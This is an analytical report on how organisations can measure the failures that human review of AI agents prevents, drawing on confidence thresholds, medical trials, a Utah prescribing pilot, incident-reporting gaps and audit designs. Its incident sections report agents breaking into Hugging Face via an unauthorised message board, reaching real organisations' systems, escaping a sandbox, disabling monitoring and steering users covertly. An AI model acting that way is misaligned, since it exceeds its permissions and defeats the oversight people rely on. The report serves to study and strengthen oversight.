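| 22.4% | 83.9% | 0.21 | 81.7% | 0.11 |
| 0.8% | 75.9% | 0.37 | 75.8% | 0.27 |

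With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, the last cut in review adds about eight times as many failures per review removed as the first, because it removes review from the cases in which Opus 5 was least confident. This is the same steep pattern as in Meta's risk scores for code, but here it comes only from the agent's stated confidence.

The right-hand side of the table includes a negative rate. Opus 5 gets about 85% of its most confident cases right, so handing those cases to people who get 80% right makes the results worse. The formula for escaped failures can't produce a negative rate because it assumes that reviewers only stop faults, whereas in READY a reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

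Both success rates are assumptions, and the main results use 90%. When Chatrath and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with 80%, the average share of cases sent to review, across all agents and targets, rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. With perfect reviewers, the average would be 38.9%. At the 76% target, the number of agents that had to send every case to a person rose from one to nine.

Some of this rise comes from the five-point margin. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, a target above 75% requires a combined reliability above 80% on the first half of the cases, which an agent can reach only if the answers it keeps are right more often than the reviewers'. The margin also explains why, under the main assumption, every agent needed review of more than 90% of its cases once the target reached 85%. That target requires 90% reliability on the first half, and the reviewers are assumed to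 be right no more than 90% of the time.

Still, the assumed rates are generous. Opus 5's threshold for the 76% target sent 84 of the 375 held-out cases to review. The published results imply that the agent had 44 of these right and 40 wrong. For 90% of the 84 to be right after review, the clinicians would have to correct about 32 of the 40 errors, a catch rate of 79%, without making any of the 44 right answers wrong. Even the pessimistic 80% assumption implies a catch rate of 58%. Anthropic measured a catch rate of 13.6% for people approving commands, which is a very different task. At that rate, the clinicians would correct about five errors, and reviewing 22.4% of the cases would raise reliability from 75.5% to only 76.9%.

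The results also depend on what counts as a failure. In 21.9% of runs, the agent's investigation had a serious defect, though some of those runs still gave a correct answer. When the researchers counted these runs as failures too, the average share of cases sent to review rose to 69.8%. They describe Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 as undeployable under this stricter definition, but in their results both models qualify at the 76% target, with 41.6% and 46.9% of cases reviewed, respectively.

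An organisation may not need an agent's stated confidence for every part of its rule for choosing which answers to review. The researchers also tested sending every "indeterminate" answer to review and applying the confidence threshold only to the yes and no answers. This needed slightly less review on average (48.9% of cases, compared with 53.0%), because indeterminate answers were right only 49% of the time and definite ones 76%. The researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The type of answer can therefore help decide what to review, though the pattern might not hold for a different set of patients.

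### Giving agents help on the same tasks

Saved runs can't show what happens when a person steps in halfway, so researchers have to run the agent again for each kind of help. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) did this with a web-browsing agent built at Microsoft and 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. An AI model stood in for the person. It commented on the agent's plan, answered when the agent asked for help and supplied a final answer if the agent gave none. They tested two of these simulated users, one that ran on a stronger model than the agent did and one that ran on the same model but had a human-written plan for solving each question.

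*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used real people as reviewers. It gave three agents 322 simple jobs that clients had once paid for on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Expert freelancers graded each result against 5 to 20 criteria and commented on each one. A job counted as complete only if the result met every criterion labelled critical or important. Most of the failed jobs then went back to the agent, with the comments, for one more attempt.

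| Agent | Source of help | Tasks completed alone | Tasks completed with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | Simulated user, stronger model | 30.3% | 42.6% |
| Magentic-UI | Simulated user, given a solution plan | 30.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Expert freelancers, one round | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert freelancers, one round | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | Expert freelancers, one round | 19.6% | 33.5% |

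The experiments don't measure the same thing, although their gains look similar. Mozannar and colleagues emphasise how little help the agent needed, since it asked the user with the plan for help in only 10% of tasks. That figure excludes the comments on the agent's plan at the start and the 18% of tasks in which the agent relied on the user for the final answer. The simulated user also gave the answer away by accident in up to 6% of tasks. If all of those tasks counted as successes, they would account for about ten of the 35 extra tasks completed.

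Mozannar and colleagues' view that their results are a lower bound on the value of human feedback seems too optimistic. They reason that a real user can step in at any moment, whereas the simulated one mostly waits to be asked. But the simulated user also reads every request and never gets bored, and it was either smarter than the agent or already knew how to solve the problem. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, people supervising the same system mostly got the aquarium-pass task wrong, even though they could edit the plan and try several times. Those researchers chose tasks that were likely to cause trouble, so the two studies' success rates aren't comparable, but a simulated user is clearly a poor substitute for a person who might believe the agent's log.

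The Upwork experiment used real freelancers as reviewers, and a list of exactly what to check made faults easy for them to find. The researchers used the freelancers' marks to decide which jobs had failed, so the catch rate was 100% by construction. Yi and colleagues measured the repair rate, meaning how often an agent fixes its work once someone has told it what is wrong. About one in five failed jobs passed on the second attempt. For Claude Sonnet 4, roughly 40 jobs in 100 passed at first and another 11 passed after feedback. The freelancers caught the failures in the remaining 49, but an organisation would still need a person to do that work.

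Some of the repaired jobs might have passed on a second attempt without any feedback, because agents' work varies by chance from one attempt to the next. Yi and colleagues report no comparison in which agents tried again without feedback, so the gain of 11 to 14 percentage points combines the effects of feedback and a second attempt.

The freelancers' comments seem to have helped weak agents most. In engineering and architecture, the largest category with 91 jobs, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 56% to 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 33% to 56% and GPT-5 from 30% to 51%. If this holds generally, each round of human help will prevent fewer failures as agents improve, and results from these 2025 agents will overstate how much the same help would benefit current ones. Both experiments mostly compare help with no help. Yi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a second round of feedback but only predicted what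 a second round would do for the other two agents, so there is still little evidence about how failure rates change as the amount of help increases.

### Breast screening with 44% fewer readings

The best experiment on reducing human checks comes from medicine. In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read every scan. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women to either this double reading or a new procedure in which software scored each scan for risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read each low- or intermediate-risk scan and two read each high-risk scan, with the software's findings to support them.

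About 90% of the scans in the AI group had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means roughly 11,000 readings for every 10,000 women, compared with 20,000 with two readers per scan, which fits the 44% reduction in reading workload that the trial reported.

An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 6.1 cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with double reading. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so at that stage the results supported only the conclusion that detection hadn't fallen. With AI, 2.2% of women were called back for further tests, compared with 2.0% without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. In a later analysis, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization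 on cancer screening*, the detection rate was 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%.

Screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers doesn't necessarily mean missing fewer harmful ones. The closest equivalent to an escaped failure is an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The trial has now reported an interval cancer rate 12% lower in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether the interval cancer rate was meaningfully worse under the new procedure than under double reading, and it wasn't. The share of cancers that screening caught did rise significantly, by 6.7 percentage points.

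MASAI removed about 8,800 readings per 10,000 women with no sign of extra failures, but it changed three things at once. It removed second readings, used a risk score to decide which ones to remove, and gave the remaining readers the software's help. No group of women had just one reader and no AI, so we can't know from this trial how many cancers the missing second readers would have found. Because MASAI assigned women at random, we can rule out that those with fewer readings were healthier to begin with. No field study of agents can rule this out for its own cases.

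Radiologists also spend time on women who are called back after screening. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if the share of women called back rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, this work would grow from 6.2 to 10.8 person-years. The increase would more than cancel the time saved by replacing one of two readers with AI. Recalls barely changed in MASAI, but an organisation that introduces an automated reviewer for its agents should count the time people spend on its false alarms.

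Part of the trial's approach should carry over to agents. Dangerous commands are rare among an agent's actions, just as cancer is rare among the women screened, and a score that directs human attention to the riskiest cases can plausibly help with both. Following every case long enough to find the missed ones would also work for some agent output, such as payments that someone later reconciles.

But a radiologist still read every scan in the MASAI mammography trial. Most organisations have at most one person checking an agent's work, so the review they are thinking of cutting is the first human reading, and the trial did not test that. An AI model that reviews an agent's work may also be built much like the agent and so make the same mistakes. It would then be a weaker replacement for a human reader than MASAI's software, which had no part in causing the cancers it looked for. And mammograms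 change slowly, whereas a company may replace its agent several times during a trial that long.

### Utah's staged cut in physician review

A pilot in Utah is closer to the decision that organisations face, because the plan is to remove the only human check before an AI system's decision takes effect. In January 2026, the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose system talks to patients and renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. According to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one.

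The agreement reduces review in stages. According to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, a physician checks each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every decision afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported that review would then fall to 10% of interactions. It also described the first stage as 250 renewals for each category of medication, which could mean many more checks in total. In every stage, the system is supposed to refer complex cases to a clinician, and pharmacists can send any renewal to a Doctronic physician.

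In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. That was still true about seven months into the pilot, when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described it as being in its first stage. The pilot had therefore produced no evidence by then about what happens when physicians review less.

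Data that Utah released in May show that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians disagreed with 9% of the recommended renewals. When people review everything, the marginal failure rate is q × c, which is the share of all items that a reviewer rightly stops. An organisation can count that share without knowing q or c. Faults that the physicians miss don't affect it, because those faults get through with or without the review. If every disagreement in Utah was a fault rightly stopped, ending the check would add nine faulty renewals for every 100 that the system recommends.

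The true figure could be quite different from 9%. A physician might disagree over something minor, or might be wrong. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in a high rate of agreement, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The state has started an independent review. Until its results are available, 9% is a rough estimate of how often one group of physicians would have decided differently. It doesn't show how much harm the renewals would have done.

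The later stages would allow a before-and-after comparison, but an imperfect one, because different patients will use the system in each stage and Doctronic may update it in between. Physicians may also judge a renewal less strictly when the patient already has the medicine than when they can still stop it. Randomly assigning patients to a check before or after they get the medicine would have avoided this.

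The planned numbers are also small for detecting rare harm. If none of the first 250 patients has a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, with 95% confidence. If the next 1,000 patients have none either, the rate could still be as high as about 0.24%. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of people in Utah could use the system in its first year. For 20,000 patients, a rate of 0.24% would mean 48 serious errors, and a physician who reviews a random tenth of the interactions would see about five of them.

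## Why incident counts do not give a failure rate

If a physician in Utah reviewed only a tenth of the system's interactions and so recorded five of its 48 serious errors, someone who read only her log might conclude that the system was nearly ten times safer than it was. Public debate about AI agents relies heavily on similarly incomplete records of incidents that companies, journalists and governments have reported. To calculate a failure rate from them, we also need to know how many tasks the agents did and how many failures went unreported.

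### From a failure to a reported incident

A failure is a faulty output or action, whether or not anyone knows about it. It becomes a detected failure when a person or a monitoring system notices it, and a reported incident when someone records it and tells others. Some failures drop out at each step:

reported incidents = N × q × d × r

As before, N is the number of tasks and q is the base failure rate. People notice a share d of faults and report a share r of those they notice. Ten reported incidents could come from ten faults if people notice and report every one, or from 10,000 if they notice one in a hundred and report one in ten of those.

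In 2026, some agent failures went undetected or unreported, at least for a time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Two of them hadn't noticed when Anthropic contacted them, and it had not yet reached the third. These failures might have stayed undetected if Anthropic hadn't searched its own records. OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, and the company knew about it for weeks before disclosing it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*.

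One team in an organisation can also notice a problem without its leaders finding out. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen early signs of the same behaviour in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Whether OpenAI had "detected" the problem by then depends on whether it was enough for the internal team to know, or whether the leaders had to know too.

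An agent can make its later failures harder to detect. Pistillo and colleagues cite cases in which OpenAI's agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

### Less review, fewer recorded faults

Human reviewers both stop faults and record them, so an organisation that cuts review also records a smaller share of its faults. Suppose reviewers in the invented organisation record every fault they stop, and customers later report one in ten of the faults that escape.

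| Invented figures, per month | Review everything | Review a random 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Faults before review | 400 | 400 |
| Faults recorded by reviewers | 240 | 48 |
| Escaped failures | 160 | 352 |
| Escaped failures that customers report | 16 | 35 |
| All recorded faults | 256 | 83 |

Reviewers record 80% fewer faults, while escaped failures more than double. Customer reports rise by much less than reviewer reports fall, so the recorded total falls by two thirds. A manager who tracks that total would think safety had greatly improved just after a decision that made the organisation less safe.

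The recorded total would fall at any reporting rate below 100%, not just at one in ten. The 192 faults that reviewers no longer stop were all recorded before, but now each is recorded only if someone notices and reports it later. Customer reports alone would correctly suggest that more faults took effect in this example, since they rise from 16 to 35. An organisation should therefore count the faults it stopped separately from those that took effect.

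Dividing by the number of reviews also helps if reviewers choose tasks at random. They then find faults in 2.4% of the tasks they review under either policy, which correctly suggests that the agent hasn't changed. If they review the riskiest 20% of tasks instead, they record 168 faults in 2,000 reviews, or 8.4%. The agent's fault rate then appears more than three times as high, although only the choice of tasks has changed.

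Closer monitoring puts more failures on the record. After its three incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the monitors found models had used various faults in the set-up of Anthropic's test environments, though none of these cases compromised outside systems. A company that never looked would have recorded none of them. Monitors also raise false alarms, so an organisation that counts alerts can overstate its failures. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people who operate it or miss critical failures.

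### Six incidents, dozens or tens of thousands

Three very different counts became public within about ten days in September 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported six cases from OpenAI, which was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then spoke of "dozens" of cases in which agents had accessed information without authorisation, according to *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (Anews, 2026). *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, later reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

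These counts measure different things. OpenAI's six are cases it chose to disclose. Mills's figure comes from unnamed sources and covers any step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including failed attempts to get around restrictions and some tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most of these incidents aren't known to have caused real-world harm.

Her sources point out that even a small percentage of misbehaviour can produce such a total, because the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. That caution is reasonable, but we can't calculate a rate from it. The rate would be about 2% if 20,000 incidents came from 900,000 runs, but 45% if 90,000 came from 200,000. Some of the incidents also happened outside testing, so they don't belong in either calculation.

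### What the public record contains

An incident can help a leader decide how much review to pay for only if she knows, at a minimum, what review was in place, how long the incident took to detect, and how many other runs were done under the same conditions.

OpenAI has published a good deal about the first two for the Hugging Face break-in. It had automated systems that monitor agents' written reasoning, but didn't run them on the evaluations involved. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert led the company to investigate on 19 July, and it connected its own agents to the break-in the next day. The delay before the alert was therefore eight days counted from the break-in, or more than two months counted from 12 May, when an agent first left a message for others in a place where it wasn't supposed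 to communicate.

The number of runs is known much less precisely. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with the evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, so the share that attacked could be anywhere from under 1% to 7%. The 700 also weren't independent failures, because the agents influenced one another through the board. The whole episode would probably appear as one incident on a public list, even though about 700 agents attacked.

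OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later (METR, 2026). Investigators can use evidence from those weeks to describe the attack in detail, but not to establish how often agents misbehaved in May.

Anthropic's incidents took longer to find. The earliest happened in April. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its transcripts on 23 July, and it identified all three incidents the next day. Its list of measures that could have revealed the problem sooner includes monitoring the evaluation logs in real time and reading the transcripts more thoroughly. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic published the exact number of runs it searched.

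In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access. As described earlier, a monitor flagged the run within 15 minutes, but the run continued for two and a half hours after a person began reviewing it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* adds that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, so someone had to stop it by hand. About four weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity within 30 minutes of the most severe alerts unless they could show the alert was false. If this alert was in that class, the person responsible missed the limit by about two hours.

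| Incident | Review in place | Time to detection | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Automated monitors not running; some staff had seen early signs | Eight days from break-in to alert | Tens of thousands of agents |
| Anthropic's three organisations | No real-time monitoring of evaluation logs | About three months for the earliest | 141,006 runs searched |
| OpenAI's September training run | Automated monitor and a human reviewer | 15 minutes | No public total |

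In the September run, the agent sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including a question about the capital of France. The incident is on record partly because the monitoring worked. A company with weaker monitoring might have missed such a minor breach and listed one fewer incident.

The delay between an incident and its disclosure includes both the time the company took to notice the incident and the time it then took to tell anyone. Better monitoring would shorten only the time to notice. For example, OpenAI disclosed in September that its models had disrupted an Australian government website earlier in the year, according to Hindustan Times.

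### Rates that do have a denominator

Anthropic's count comes closest to a failure rate. Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, ended in unauthorised access to a real organisation. Four of the six were attempts at the same test scenario and hit the same organisation, so the rate is based on only three separate events.

The denominator is also broader than it seems. It includes every run in which the model could have obtained internet access, but the incidents happened in one outside partner's evaluations, where a misunderstanding had left the connection open. If only one run in a hundred had an open connection like this, the rate among those runs would be about 0.4%, a hundred times the rate for all runs.

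A later search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is about one incident in 120 million transcripts, compared with about one in 47,000 runs in the earlier search, which found three in 141,006. The later search presumably covered a great deal of work in which nothing comparable could have gone wrong, so the 2,500-fold difference doesn't mean the models became that much safer.

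Testers know how many runs they started, so they can calculate a rate for whatever they count, but the test conditions may be unusual. Mills cites Anthropic's report that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a secure test environment in 1.5% of runs. Those runs were adversarial experiments in which the model couldn't solve the task without escaping. The result can help someone design a secure environment, but an insurance company can't use it to estimate how often an agent will mishandle a claim.

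In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, agents took unauthorised actions online. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that models from both companies did so. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol model carried out two such actions. The agents had open internet access but no explicit rules for using it, which the institute considers a possible contributing cause. A failure rate from this test would therefore apply to agents with a hacking task and unclear permissions. An office agent with clear limits might fail far less often, or in ways the test did not cover.

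An agent's failure rate can vary greatly with the conditions it runs under. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. Running the model with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but even a much smaller effect would make it unsafe to apply a rate from internal testing to customers' agents.

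None of these rates shows the value of human review, because each describes one set of safeguards.

### What databases and reporting laws ask for

Public incident databases have the same gaps as the reports they collect. The AI Incident Database, probably the best known, groups news articles and other reports by incident and lists the date, the developer, the deployer and those harmed. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have classified some entries by how autonomous the system was, including whether a person had to approve its actions. This classification is rough and does not give the share of actions a person reviewed. The database also has no field for the number of tasks the system completed without incident. Aviation authorities, by comparison, can publish accidents per flight or per hour flown because airlines record every flight.

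Laws could require companies to report the missing numbers, but so far they mostly don't. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. As enacted in 2025, the act requires each report to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't require developers to report how many tasks the model had carried out or how much of its work people reviewed.

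Most failures in ordinary business use would also fall outside that law, which mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A developer generally has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so companies that do less to look for incidents will tend to have fewer to report.

Pistillo and colleagues find a similar gap in existing and proposed rules, which they say mostly do not require companies to disclose specific information about how much review they have handed over to AI agents. Each company publishes such information using its own measures, so even a complete list of one company's incidents would be hard to compare with another's.

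### Do few incidents show that thin oversight is safe?

Many organisations let agents work with little human review, and most haven't reported a serious incident. Someone might conclude that thin oversight is safe. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Agents do a large amount of work under thin oversight.
2. If thin oversight let many serious failures through, people would report many incidents.
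3. People have reported few incidents relative to the amount of work.

Good evidence supports the first premise for the AI companies' internal agents and for some software projects. The third premise is plausible, but "few" could mean OpenAI's six or the tens of thousands under investigation, and no one has published the total amount of work.

The second premise is the weak one because it assumes that people notice failures whether or not they review the work. That is reasonable for obvious failures. If agents wiped a large company's customer database every week, customers would find out and journalists would write about it. The assumption is much less reasonable for a subtly wrong figure in a report, or for an intrusion that even the affected organisation misses.

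In the invented organisation, 352 failures escape each month with a random 20% review, compared with 160 under full review. If each escaped failure independently has a 1% chance of becoming a public report, the chance of a month with no reports is about 3% under the 20% policy and 20% under full review. Such a month would be real evidence that fewer failures are escaping. If the chance of a report is only 0.1%, the figures are 70% and 85%, so a month with no reports is likely under either policy and would be almost no evidence of which one the organisation has.

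Even if all three premises held, few incidents might only mean that the agents rarely fail, with or without reviewers.

### Do incidents under thin oversight show that it caused them?

Someone might use the same cases to argue the opposite, that thin oversight caused the incidents. Agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI's monitors weren't running on their evaluation, and Anthropic's models reached real organisations while no one was monitoring the logs in real time.

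This also assumes that more oversight would have stopped them. OpenAI offers some support for that, saying the monitoring system it had by late August would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI also improved its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour using what it learned from its investigation, so the later system may have had an advantage that no monitor could have had in July. The system is also automated, so the claim doesn't establish that more human reviewers would have caught the agents.

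People did see some of the warning signs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. Reviewing more transcripts might not have changed the result unless staff had also become better at passing on what they found. The September run had a related problem, because neither a fast monitor nor a prompt reviewer stopped it quickly.

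The premise looks stronger for Anthropic's incidents. If someone had read the April transcripts that month, they might have found the open connection, and the company could have closed it before the later incidents. Such a review couldn't have prevented the first incident, because it would have happened after the fact.

Removing other causes might also have prevented the incidents. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if their instructions had been clear about which systems were in scope. In OpenAI's evaluation, the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Giving agents a safe way to abandon such tasks might have prevented more of the trouble than adding reviewers. An incident can have several such causes, and a leader who knows that thin oversight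 was one of them still doesn't know what it would cost to fix or whether another fix would be cheaper.

If people review very little of what agents do, nearly all incidents will happen in unreviewed work even if review is useless. In the invented organisation, the random 20% policy leaves 80% of tasks unreviewed. If reviewers caught nothing, 80% of escaped failures would come from those tasks. If reviewers caught 60% of the failures in the tasks they checked, the share would be 91% (320 of 352). The evidence that review helps is the difference between 80% and 91%, which can't be calculated without knowing what share of all tasks went unreviewed.

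Safety staff might review only one transcript in 10,000. Of the failures that escape, 99.99% would then come from unreviewed work if the reviewers caught nothing, and 100% would if they caught every failure they saw. A list of incidents would look almost the same in both cases, however long it grew.

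## What an organisation's leader could measure

An organisation knows how many tasks its agents did, and it can check the ones that nobody complained about. Public lists of incidents don't include this information. It is enough for the organisation to estimate its marginal failure rate if it first defines what counts as a failure and then audits tasks against that definition. The same audit has to cover tasks done with more review and with less, or a comparison between them means little.

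### Define failure and severity

Lijo counts as a defect anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or a made-up citation. That works for almost any task, but different people may send back different things. A leader can check this by having two people separately grade the same 100 outputs. Their raw agreement will look high regardless, because most outputs are fine. In Jarmak's example, two graders each fail ten of 100 outputs, but have only five of those failures in common. They agree on 90 outputs, yet score only about 0.44 on kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When graders disagree this much, a change of auditor could look like a change in the failure rate.

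Each failure also needs a severity class, and the organisation should define the classes in writing before anyone sees results. Otherwise a manager who favours less review can decide after seeing the results that the worst failure was minor.

A leader also needs a rule for counting near misses. An agent that opens a file it had no permission to read may do no harm, and an audit of the agent's finished report won't reveal that it opened the file. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a separate count of attempts by AI systems to subvert their developers' work, including failed attempts, which are one kind of near miss.

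### Log the review that each task gets

Chan and colleagues also propose a detailed log, as part of what they call oversight effectiveness retrospectives. For each AI-generated output, a company would record:

- whether a person reviewed it, and in what way
- how much AI helped with the review
- what defects anyone found, and how severe they were
- when each defect came to light (during review, after review but before the output went into use, or later).

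The organisation would then use the log to compare the share of defective outputs between levels of oversight. The proposal is for companies that automate AI research, but an insurer could keep the same log for claims. Chan and colleagues expect this measure to take more effort than the other oversight measures they recommend to companies, partly because people and agents often produce an output together, so someone has to track who wrote which part.

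A leader who wants the marginal failure rate also needs to record the minutes spent on review, the agent's version, the task's risk score, and the task's probability of being reviewed. Jarmak suggests recording how often reviewers approve something without opening the available evidence, which is an easily measured sign of weak oversight. The organisation also needs a list of what its agents may do without asking, to cover actions that never trigger a prompt. Chan and colleagues propose this list as a separate measure.

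The number of items reviewed and the approval rate are the easiest figures to get from such a log, and companies often report them, but neither measures how many failures review prevents. Suppose Firm A and Firm B each review 10,000 tasks a month and approve 97% of them. At Firm A, 240 of the 300 rejected tasks are faulty, while reviewers at Firm B reject 300 good tasks and approve every faulty one. Ending review would add 240 failures a month at Firm A and none at Firm B, even though the two firms would report identical figures.

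An independent person could tell the two firms apart by grading the 300 rejected tasks, mixed with some approved ones, without seeing the reviewers' verdicts. This is probably the cheapest measurement available. At Firm A, she would find 240 correct rejections in 10,000 reviews, or 0.024 per review. That equals the marginal failure rate of ending review, as long as no later check would catch the same faults and nobody would work differently without review. A leader can do the same calculation for each risk band to see which reviews stop the fewest faults.

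Comparing recorded defects between reviewed and unreviewed tasks is less reliable, because review increases the number recorded. Suppose the invented organisation reviews a random half of its tasks, and customers report one escaped failure in ten. It will record 128 defects in the 5,000 reviewed tasks (120 from reviewers and eight from customers) and only 20 in the 5,000 unreviewed tasks. Reviewed work will look more than six times as faulty, even though 80 failures escaped from it and 200 escaped from the unreviewed work. A company could make this error in the retrospectives if it counted every recorded defect instead of only those that escaped.

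Bodkin and colleagues object instead that retrospectives are lagging indicators and give no clear point at which automation has gone too far. A company that waits for failures to appear can't avoid the delay, but its leader can set her own limit in advance.

### Audit a random sample blind

To count escaped failures fairly, the organisation has to look equally hard for them in every task. Someone outside the team draws finished tasks at random, including those that no one reviewed, and removes comments, approvals and other traces of review. An independent checker then grades the final outputs against the written definition. Where an automated monitor chooses what people see, Jarmak recommends also sampling cases it didn't flag, including the kinds it is likely to fail on.

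Most organisations will want to audit more of the risky tasks, because that is where most of the faults are. They can, if they weight the results afterwards. Suppose the invented organisation reviews its riskiest 20% of tasks and then audits half of that group but only one in 20 of the rest. Each audited task stands for all the tasks that had the same chance of selection:

| Tasks (invented figures) | Number | Audited | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
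|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 56 | 2 | 112 |
| Other 80% | 8,000 | 400 | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,400 | 62 | – | 232 |

Dividing 62 by 1,400 would give a failure rate of 4.4%, almost double the true 2.3%. The weighted estimate is right on average but imprecise, because each failure found in the safer group counts as 20. Six failures in 400 tasks are consistent with about 44 to 260 failures in the whole safer group. An organisation that plans to stop reviewing its safest tasks should therefore audit more of them than their low risk seems to require.

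Auditors also miss faults. Lijo points out that missing the same share of faults in both groups makes the difference between the groups look smaller but can't create a difference where none exists. An audit that finds 80% of faults would measure failure rates of 1.6% and 3.52% as 1.28% and 2.82%. A more serious problem is an audit that is better at finding some kinds of fault than others. If reviewers remove the obvious faults and leave the subtle ones, an auditor who also finds only obvious faults will make review look more effective than it is.

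Together, the audit and the blind check of rejections give the share of ordinary faults that reviewers catch. If the blind check confirms that reviewers stopped 240 faults and the audit implies that they missed another 160, they caught 60%.

### Plant known flaws

An audit will find too few examples of a rare fault to measure how often reviewers catch it. The organisation can instead plant known faults, called seeded flaws, among real items and count how many the reviewers stop. Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 testers.

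Other fields already run tests using cases with known answers. Pistillo and colleagues give two examples from the United States. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests each airport screener's attention during ordinary work by projecting fictitious weapons onto live X-ray images and measuring how often the screener spots them. To check that their whole process produces the right answer, clinical laboratories must analyse samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients, or face sanctions.

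Running such a programme for years doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from it. In reports that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the US Government Accountability Office urged the TSA in 2016 to make its testing data complete and use them fully to improve training. In 2019 it called for more tests based on risk and urged the TSA to address the vulnerabilities it had found.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for companies that build advanced AI. A company would place seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all of its agents' activity and report the share that gets past both automated monitors and human reviewers. This end-to-end miss rate is useful, but a leader also needs separate results for monitors and reviewers. If monitors flag 700 of 1,000 seeded flaws and reviewers stop 420 of those, the end-to-end miss rate is 58%. Reviewers miss 280 of the flagged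 flaws, and the other 300 never reach them. More careful reviewing could catch more of the 280 but none of the 300.

Apollo Research has already tested two automated reviewers, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review, by inserting failures into real agent runs to see what they miss. Pistillo and colleagues report that no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

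The method also works for larger decisions. Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving managers flawed proposals from an agent and counting how many they override. They cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been secretly told to favour. To judge how much it swayed them, we would also need to know how often people chose those options without the agent's influence.

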